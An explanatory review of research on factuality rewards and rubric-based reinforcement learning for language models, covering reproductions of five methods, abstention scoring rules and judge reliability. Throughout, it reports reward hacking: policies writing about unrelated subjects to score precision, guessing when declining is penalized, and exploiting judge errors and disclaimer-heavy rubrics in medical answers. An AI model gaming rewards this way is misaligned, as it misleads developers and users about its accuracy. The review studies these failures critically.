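The Meta method is one of five that Amatya and colleagues retrained in 2026 to find out whether published gains in factual accuracy hold up. They rebuilt each method in its original setup, then applied all five to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ran the same tests on the results. They call the Meta method FactGRPO. The five methods reward different things:

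- FLAME rewards factual precision. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, rank a model's answers to factual questions by precision and use DPO to teach it to prefer the better ones.
- FactAlign rewards precision and detail together. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, label an answer as good if its F1@100 beats the model's own average. They also label each sentence.
- KnowRL rewards short answers. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, give 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A wrong answer can earn back up to a point for supported facts in its reasoning.
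- FactGRPO rewards the share of claims that have support, plus a small bonus for relevance.
- FAITH rewards a match with a short answer key, plus a bonus or penalty for how well the model seems to know the subject. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, estimate this by asking the model each question several times.

### Results in the original setups

None of the five reproduced in full. The table leaves out KnowRL, whose reported gain did reproduce, though for a bad reason.

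| Method and measure | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, gain in biography precision over ordinary alignment | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME, helpfulness win rate against ordinary alignment | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| FactGRPO, change in biography precision | +21.2 points | +1.1 points |
| FAITH, gain from reinforcement learning without retrieval | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

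In the rerun, FLAME kept about half its advantage in accuracy, but not at the same level of helpfulness. The advantage is also smaller than it sounds, because the DPO step that rewarded precision slightly lowered biography precision, from 49.5% to 47.9% in the original paper and from 54.6% to 54.2% in the rerun. FLAME came out ahead because ordinary DPO lowered precision more, and because FLAME's supervised stage gave DPO a more precise model to start from. In the rerun, the finished model was only 0.3 points more precise than one given ordinary fine-tuning and no DPO.

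FactAlign's released model did improve on its base model by 2.7 points of F1@100, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. The retrained version didn't use the general-purpose preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in. Their own score also fell slightly without it, from 61.74 to 61.33, so the published gain seems to depend on that data as well as the factuality labels.

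Reinforcement learning with FAITH's reward contributed 1.2 of the roughly ten points that the full system gained in the published results. The rest came with a final stage that looks up Wikipedia passages and corrects the answer. Amatya and colleagues couldn't rebuild that stage because its training data was unavailable at the time.

### One model, the same tests

For short answers, the common benchmark used 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. GPT-4o graded these answers. For long answers, the benchmark used VeriScore to check about 490 biographies and about 250 answers to factual instructions from the Alpaca-Fact set.

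| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, declined | TruthfulQA, right | Claims per biography | Biography precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before factuality training | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% |
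| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% |

No method clearly beat the model it started from. Only two gains were statistically significant, and both appeared only after the researchers removed irrelevant claims from the biographies. One was in FAITH's precision, on answers that averaged less than one claim. The other was a 0.017 rise in FactGRPO's F1@20, which was not significant when they set K to 23 instead of 20.

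Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards optimize for length, format or brevity, but their results suggest that the rewards had little effect. When they tested each model after its supervised stage, before applying any reward, most of the changes were already there. At that point, FactGRPO declined only 41.6% of SimpleQA questions and answered only 23.6% of TruthfulQA correctly, and KnowRL's biography precision had fallen to 27.0%. Training with the rewards then changed short-answer accuracy by less than one percentage point and long-answer precision by less than three.

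### Changing the subject

FactGRPO's reward does have the flaw that Amatya and colleagues describe. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the policy replied that it might have no information on him. It then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous ones. The precision term gave this response 0.93 out of 1. When asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, the policy described the Shaolin Temple and earned 0.84. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa.

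A typical biography from the retrained policy has about 10 supported claims out of 25, which scores 0.38. If the judge rates it relevant, the bonus raises the score to 0.48, still far below the score for general remarks about gardening. The fewer accurate claims a policy can make about a person, the more reward it gains by writing about something else.

It's harder to show that training taught the policy to do this. Amatya and colleagues report that 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contain claims that are true but irrelevant, and they call this reward hacking. But that was the lowest share among the methods that write long answers, which ranged from 36% to 46%. FactGRPO's biographies averaged about 1.1 such claims, down from 1.4 before training, though on Alpaca-Fact the average rose slightly, from 4.0 to 4.4. The reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718 during training, so the policy had hardly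 learned to raise it by any means. Meta's own runs, in which GPT-4o's preference for the answers fell as precision rose, are better evidence that the flaw matters.

### Three-word biographies

FAITH's biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to 3. This happened entirely in the supervised stage, which trains the model to reproduce answer keys from quiz datasets, usually a name or a date. Reinforcement learning left the average at 3. Its reward gave the model no incentive to write more, because it accepts any answer that contains the key or is part of it.

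The resulting model had the highest biography precision in the table. On Alpaca-Fact, VeriScore found no claims in most of the model's answers, so its precision depends on how those answers are counted. Precision is 10.1%, the worst result, if they count as zero, and 78.1%, among the best, if the average leaves them out.

FAITH also never learned to decline, although the system classified between 17% and 56% of the questions in each dataset as ones the model didn't know. Dong and colleagues' reward formula may explain why. It gives 1 point for a correct answer and adds a bonus of +2, +1, −1 or −2. The bonus depends on the question and is the same for every answer to it, so it can't favor one answer over another. Only the point for correctness can, and "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong guess.

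### What declining is worth

That kind of grading never gives a model a reason to admit it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a one-line proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, which is never less than the 0 for declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. They compare language models to students who are always taking an exam with no penalty for guessing.

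Paying for abstention, or penalizing errors, changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns a, a wrong one costs c, and declining earns d. Answering is worth pa − (1 − p)c on average, which beats declining if

p > (d + c)/(a + c)

KnowRL gives a reward of 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which exceeds the reward for declining only if p is above 2/3. The credit for supported facts lowers this threshold somewhat. If the reasoning behind a wrong answer gets the full extra point, the wrong answer scores 0 in total and the threshold drops to 1/2.

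The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. The table shows the SimpleQA results under three rules, along with a hypothetical model that declines every question. The middle rule gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right-or-wrong | 1, −1, 0 | KnowRL's 2, −1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34 | 154 | 812 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.73 |
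| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 0.05 | −0.48 | −0.02 |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.90 | −0.85 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Right-or-wrong grading ranks FactGRPO and FAITH above the model they started from. FactGRPO answered 18 more questions correctly than that model, but also 380 more incorrectly. Under KnowRL's rule, the model that never answers ranks first, which is arguably fair given how few of SimpleQA's questions these models can answer correctly.

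Ren and colleagues reported that KnowRL training raised their model's SimpleQA accuracy from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 questions and found a similar rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%. But this measure leaves out the questions a model declines, and the score rose because the released model declined far more of them. Before training, the model declined 10.2% of the questions and answered nine of the other 449 correctly. The released model declined 93.0% and answered two of the remaining 35 correctly.

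The released model's wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, so someone who would rather hear "I don't know" than a falsehood would prefer it. But it didn't become more knowledgeable, even though a rise in accuracy would suggest that it had. A later version of the KnowRL paper reports wrong answers and refusals separately and shows a smaller shift of the same kind. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 1.67%.

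Ren and colleagues also tried giving a reward of −1 for declining, the same as for a wrong answer. The policy declined more at first but later began guessing, and 78.7% of its SimpleQA answers were wrong. They call this reward hacking. By the formula above, the threshold for answering had dropped to zero, so the reward favored even an unlikely guess over declining.

### Moving the threshold

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *TruthRL*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave the model retrieved documents. Their main reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. They also varied the reward for declining while keeping the other two fixed. Before training, the model answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly.

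| Payment for declining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (same as wrong) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The policies followed the incentive in every row, and the changes were roughly as large as the formula predicts. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% should make the policy stop answering questions it would get right 50% to 75% of the time. The share of questions it answered fell by 9.7 percentage points, and the share it answered correctly fell by 6.1 points. The second drop is 63% of the first, which is within the predicted range. The same ratio is 17% when the threshold rises from 0% to 25%, also within range, but 13% when it rises from 25% to 50%, which is lower than predicted. These are separate training runs, so a perfect fit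 would be surprising.

A reward of zero for abstaining scored best on the paper's main measure, the share right minus the share wrong. But that measure uses the same weights as this reward, which has a threshold of 50%, so it favors it. A hospital might prefer the last row. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty gives only one balance between accuracy and coverage. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, for example "Answer only if you are more than 75% confident", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, where t is the threshold. Subtracting 1 from each of KnowRL's rewards gives 1, −2 and 0, which is the same rule with t = 2/3, but KnowRL builds the threshold into the model, so a user can't change it.

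### When a policy stops trying

The formula shows which behavior the reward favors, but training doesn't always produce that behavior. If a policy answers a question four times under KnowRL's rule, with three wrong answers and one "I don't know", the scores are −1, −1, −1 and 1. The average is −0.5, so declining gets an advantage of +1.5. Right-or-wrong grading would have given all four the same score, and the policy would have learned nothing from them.

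Groups like this one are common early in training, and they always push toward declining. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the result an abstention trap. The policy learns to decline before it has learned which questions it could answer. Once it declines everything, all the scores in a group are equal and learning stops. The researchers applied TruthRL's reward to a set of questions people had typed into Google. Llama's wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 11.5%, but it declined 53.6% of the questions, and its right answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9%. Right-or-wrong grading had raised its right answers to 56.3%, so the policy was declining many questions it could have learned to answer. A Qwen model declined 83.0%, and its right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

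To fix this, they reward declining only if no answer in the group was right, and penalize it otherwise. They also begin training with right-or-wrong grading on part of the data, so that the policy first explores which questions it can answer. With both changes, Llama answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly.

When Amatya and colleagues reran KnowRL, four of their five runs ended up declining between 97% and 100% of the training questions. The fifth, which declined only 0.2%, followed the paper's recipe of starting with supervised training on worked answers and using a low learning rate. Its average reward, excluding points for correct formatting, was about −0.64, which means it was right at most 12% of the time. Always declining would have earned it 1. The run looked healthy only because it hadn't learned to decline. Supervised training had probably made refusals so rare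 that the policy almost never sampled one, and GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples. The settings released with KnowRL's code use a learning rate ten times higher than the paper's, and both runs at that rate collapsed into declining almost every question, which may explain why the released model declines so often.

Theory supports the idea that timing matters. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to choose between an attempt that earns a reward only if a checker accepts it and a safe option that always earns one. In one of their seven conditions, the safe option was "I don't know" on grade-school math. No run ended in collapse if attempts initially earned more on average than the safe option. Slightly below that threshold, some runs survived because training improved the attempts before the policy stopped making them. In a control on logic puzzles,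 they rewarded attempts at random with the same starting average, so better attempts earned no extra reward. Every control run below the threshold collapsed. They recommend rewarding attempts generously at first and reducing the reward later.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proves that penalizing errors, although the right policy for a rational agent, is self-defeating under certain conditions in a model trained step by step. It suggests that TruthRL avoided collapse partly because curated or retrieval-backed questions are less likely to meet those conditions.

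### How much the measurement matters

All of these comparisons depend on automatic graders, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing the grader changed scores more than any method raised them. The table shows how much the scores of the model before factuality training changed with the grader, next to the largest gain from any of the five methods on the same score.

| Change in measurement | Score | Before and after the change | Largest gain from any method |
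|---|---|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant claims | Biography precision | 35.1% → 28.3% | 2.3 points |
| Remove irrelevant claims | Alpaca-Fact precision | 61.8% → 49.1% | 0.6 points |
| Check against Wikipedia, not the web | Biography precision | 35.1% → 14.0% | 2.3 points |
| Replace GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as judge | TruthfulQA, right | 41.6% → 46.6% | 1.9 points |

The 2.3-point figure is for FAITH, the model with the three-word biographies. FactGRPO lost about 18 points on TruthfulQA and FAITH lost about 25. Both losses were larger than these effects, and with a different judge, both models still did much worse than the others.

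The choice of evidence can also change which method looks better. FactGRPO's biographies were slightly less precise than the original model's when checked against web evidence, but significantly more precise when checked against Wikipedia. The Wikipedia articles supported only about two-fifths of the claims that the web search supported, so much of the drop in measured precision with Wikipedia comes from information the articles leave out.

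When VeriScore scored the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. It also counts near-duplicates as separate claims. In one FactAlign biography, it twice credited the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader, the second time with "an" in place of "a". F1@K can also change with the set of models compared, because researchers often set K to the median number of claims among those models. Raising K from 5 to 29 lowers the original model's score on biographies from 0.44 to 0.33.

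To check VeriScore, two of the researchers labeled whether web evidence supported each of the same 300 claims, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims. Where they agreed, their labels matched 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, which means that it rarely accepts unsupported claims but often rejects claims that web evidence supports.

If these error rates applied to the original model's biographies, the true precision would be about 57%, not 35%. This estimate is rough because the sample deliberately balanced accepted and rejected claims, and the rates exclude cases where the two people disagreed. In training, such errors would mainly reduce the reward the policy gets for true claims.

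The relevance filter errs in a similar direction. The two researchers confirmed that 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but that only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. The true effect of irrelevant claims is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

### In defense of the original papers

The strongest objection to the reproduction is that it gave the methods much less training. FactGRPO got 400 steps, about 11% of the published number. On the common benchmark, every method trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model, whereas Meta had updated the whole model. Amatya and colleagues predicted before testing that FactGRPO's gain would fall far short of the published one, and they say the result limits only what the method can achieve with a tenth of the training. They trained each method once, so nobody knows how much another run would differ.

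Some of the substitutions also removed a method's distinctive feature. FLAME's central idea is to fine-tune a model on its own answers, because Lin and colleagues found that training on unfamiliar material encourages hallucination. On the common benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model was instead trained on answers written by people and by a different model, Llama-2-70B, which is close to the practice FLAME was designed to avoid.

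Testing FAITH on biographies is arguably unfair, because Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers to factual questions and trained and tested only on that. Amatya and colleagues consider biographies a fair test because the paper presents FAITH as a general method for factual accuracy. Both readings are defensible, but a developer who applied FAITH to a general assistant would still get three-word biographies.

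More training probably wouldn't improve that result, because the damage came from a supervised stage that the reproduction ran for its full published length. A small training budget doesn't explain the KnowRL result either, because Ren and colleagues trained and released that model themselves. Amatya and colleagues recommend that future papers report claim counts and abstention rates next to every factuality score. Each adds only one column to a table, and together they would have revealed both problems at once.

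## Grading checklists as rewards in medicine and science

Amatya and colleagues reran rewards that score short answers or individual claims. A rubric can cover much more, such as whether a medical answer mentions the warning signs of an emergency. But with more to cover, the judge can make more mistakes and the rubric's writer can leave more out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, trained policies on rubrics for medical and scientific questions and measured these two problems separately.

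### From a checklist to a reward

The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection of automatically generated rubrics. The 500 medical rubrics that the researchers later analyzed had about 26 criteria each. Every criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge's verdicts give a reward between 0 and 1:

R = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

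Negative weights count here as their absolute values. Suppose a rubric has three criteria for answering a question about taking ibuprofen for back pain. The answer gives the right maximum dose and says to see a doctor about numb legs, but it doesn't mention bladder problems.

| Criterion | Weight | Careful judge | Careless judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the maximum daily dose | 5 | Met | Met |
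| Says to see a doctor about numb legs and about loss of bladder control | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends adding a second anti-inflammatory drug | −2 | Avoided | Avoided |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The careless judge adds 0.3 to the reward because it overlooks half of the second criterion. If the answer also claimed that ibuprofen repairs damaged discs, neither reward would change, because no criterion covers that claim.

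Every weight in Scale's training data was positive, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. Prohibitions were worded so that a response met them by avoiding the error, for example by not fabricating any eligibility criteria.

### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice in each domain, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. All four runs used GRPO with the same settings and 16 answers per question. The researchers evaluated the results with a reference panel of three stronger judges not used in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

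Before training, they had candidate judges grade the untrained policy's answers and compared their verdicts with the panel's majority vote. "Wrongly credited" is the share of all verdicts in which the judge marked a criterion as met but the panel did not.

| Judge | Agreed, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreed, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
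| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-4o-mini was therefore not the worst candidate. It is also much cheaper to run than GPT-OSS-120B, which is partly why developers still use judges like it.

### How much of the new credit was undeserved

A policy's reward can rise because its answers improve or because it exploits more of the judge's mistakes. To tell these apart, the researchers had the policy answer the same 300 test questions after every 25 training steps. Each time, they looked only at criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and all three members reject criteria worth 8 of them, the rate is 40%.

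Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one when trained on medical questions with the weak judge. Their rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

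Even training with the weak judge improved the policy. In medicine, the panel's rubric score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450 while the training judge's score kept rising.

That plateau makes the exploitation rate harder to interpret. Suppose undeserved credit adds 6 points in every 25-step window. If real improvement adds another 9 points early in training, the rate is 40%. If it adds only 3 points later, the rate is 67%, even though the policy is gaining no more undeserved credit than before. A rising rate can therefore mean that real progress has slowed. In Scale's runs, real progress probably slowed and undeserved credit also increased, since Mahmoud and colleagues describe training as producing more undeserved credits of the same kinds.

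The two judges differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which of GPT-4o-mini's weaknesses mattered. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known weakness to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on rubric scores plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature had often appeared in good answers early in training. Rubric training without the bonus, on medical conversations, raised the policy's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 36.1. The bonus is large, but the experiment establishes cause and effect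 because the researchers changed nothing else.

### Does the panel know better?

The exploitation rate is only as accurate as the panel's rejections. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and scientific experts who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each domain as passed or failed. They measured agreement using macro-F1, which averages how well a model identifies passes and how well it identifies failures, so a model can't score well by passing everything.

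| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| All three panel members agreeing | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel is somewhat closer to the experts than the weak judge is, but no closer than the strong judge. So when the panel rejects 15% to 28% of the strong judge's new credit, the expert labels don't show whether the panel or the strong judge is right, and some of that "exploitation" may be the panel's error.

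Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they count a credit as undeserved only when all three models on the panel agree that it is. The rates would be lower bounds if the models made unrelated mistakes, but strong judges tend to make the same ones, as Gehrmann found with news summaries. The experts also graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which was trained against these judges.

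The policy trained with the weak judge also declined late in training on HealthBench, where the grader and criteria differed from the panel's. OpenAI built HealthBench from 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and Scale used GPT-4.1 to grade its policies on 1,000 of them. With the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200 and then fell to 27.7 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say the fall erased 25% of the gain, but their own figures work out to 19%. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 and stayed close to it.

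### Three ways to misread a criterion

The researchers collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs and sorted them into three main types. The invented answers below illustrate all three types using one of the researchers' sample criteria, which requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood).

| Type of error | Share | Answer that gets credit | Why it shouldn't |
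|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." | It never mentions the thinner blood. |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anemia is common because the blood is diluted." | The judge has to supply the comparison of plasma and red cells. |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "Blood volume increases during pregnancy." | It is on the right topic but makes a different claim. |

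These errors come from the judge rather than the rubric, since the grading prompt told the judge to mark a criterion as met only if every part of it held. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a similar failure in other medical training, where judges gave high marks for a criterion even though the answer lacked the information or action the criterion required. The paper calls this "Vacuous Credit".

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of limits in rubric grading generally rather than blind spots of one model. The similar proportions could also result from how the errors were sorted. GPT-5.4 first described each error in one sentence, under instructions to leave out all medical content and name the "structural requirement" the judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model then assigned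 the sentence to a type. This procedure could hardly have revealed gaps in the weak judge's medical knowledge. If GPT-4o-mini credited a wrong dose because of such a gap, the error would probably have been classed as loose matching.

### A signal for when to stop

Asking three leading models about every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a substitute that needs no judge, called the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten answers to a question with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers compute the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric.

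gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3, so removing the rubric makes a typical token about 26% less probable. A gap close to zero means the policy already writes roughly the same way without the rubric as it would with it.

Within each run, the gap closely followed the panel's rubric score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. This wasn't visible in the training judge's score, which was highest at or near the end of training. Longer answers don't explain the result, because answers grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

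The practical benefit was small, though. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lowered the panel score by 0.45 to 1.81 points on a 100-point scale. Choosing by the gap lowered it by at most 0.13 points.

The method also relies on the rubric, so it can't detect faults the rubric omits. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until nearly the end of training, which by this signal favored continuing. But the panel rated that policy lower when it graded without the rubric.

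### Better by the rubric, worse overall

For this test, the panel compared the untrained policy's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the fully trained policy from the run with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't. On 304 of the 432 questions where neither comparison ended in a tie, the panel preferred the trained policy when using the rubrics and the untrained policy when not using them.

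The same three models applied both methods, so a judge's inability to apply the rubric can't explain the reversal. In the second comparison, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column shows the changes when the researchers repeated the exercise on HealthBench conversations.

| Rating | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
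| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three panel members agreed that completeness had improved and that factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality had declined. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The stronger judge therefore reduced the loss by more than half in both fields, but even in science, the policy trained with it won only 37.6% of comparisons against the untrained policy.

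To explain what remained, the researchers used a language model to sort 12,956 medical criteria by what the judge has to check. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style, while absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as errors or invented details.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
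|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: facts and topics | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Presence: safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Presence: style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Absence: incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence: other things to leave out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, because a rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every false or irrelevant statement that might appear in one. Disclaimers improved the most, perhaps because the policy can add the same sentence about seeing a doctor to almost any answer.

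The reward partly measured accuracy, since a few criteria prohibited errors and many presence-based ones required specific true statements. But the policy risked little reward by adding doubtful statements. Its gains on presence-based criteria raised the rubric score by about 13 points out of 100, while its losses on absence-based criteria lowered it by less than 0.2. Under such a reward, the theory of omitted qualities predicts that the policy will neglect accuracy if accuracy competes with coverage.

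### More errors, or a larger share of errors?

The trained policy's medical answers were 2.8 times as long as the untrained policy's (5,778 characters against 2,086). Longer answers contain more claims and so more chances to be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues followed 200 questions through training. As the policy met more of the presence-based criteria, the number of factual claims rose (correlation 0.44), and so did the number of incorrect ones (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the criteria met (−0.01).

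The panel's rating for factual correctness depends on the number of errors in an answer, not the share of its claims that are false. The instructions call for a 7 if the answer has no detectable errors, a 5 if it has one or two, a 3 if it has three or four, and a 1 if it has five or more. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and gets a 5, while an answer with 50 claims has five errors and gets a 1, even though their factual precision is the same.

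So the fall of 0.85 points may be mostly due to the policy making more claims, and it isn't evidence that individual claims became less reliable. The number of false claims could still be the better measure for a patient who might act on any one of them. But making more claims is a different failure from starting to invent facts, and it might respond to a different remedy.

### Did the panel just prefer short answers?

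The researchers had partly instructed the panel to do this. They asked it to rate conciseness and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. The evaluation in effect used a short, general rubric that penalized padding, although Mahmoud and colleagues call it "rubric-free". The 78.4% therefore depends partly on a judgment about how much padding should count.

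A model might also favor shorter answers without being instructed to. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but designed to be no better. The score below is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
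| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

These models are older relatives of those on Scale's panel. Gemini 3 Pro lowered the trained policy's overall rating the most, by 1.39 points, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.4 and 0.74 for Claude Opus 4.6. If it had inherited the Gemini 2.5 models' preference for longer answers, it should have lowered the rating the least. A built-in preference for shorter answers is therefore not an obvious explanation, though the newer models may have different preferences.

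In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found correlations of at most about 0.01 between the verdict and the difference in length. This may not rule out a preference for length, because they found almost none even in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two judges with the strongest preference in Soumik's test. Their pairs came from a public benchmark where the longer answer may be better or worse for other reasons, which could hide such a preference.

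### Testing the explanation

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the role of presence-based criteria is correlational. They never changed the balance of a rubric to see whether the policy changed. They also trained each combination of domain and judge only once, so they can't say how much results would vary between runs.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B three times on medical rubrics from RubricHub and tested the results on HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. The average score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0, with a decline in all three runs. In response to "My baby has a fever", a trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which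 was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

The researchers also had two judges compare trained and untrained policies without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained policy, leaving out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
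| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, both judges' verdicts confirm the reversal Scale found. In science, the two judges disagree almost completely. This makes Scale's science result less certain, because its comparison of all four runs used only GPT-5.4 for the rubric-free verdicts. In dialogue and writing, both judges preferred the policies trained on rubrics, so these rewards don't always make answers worse.

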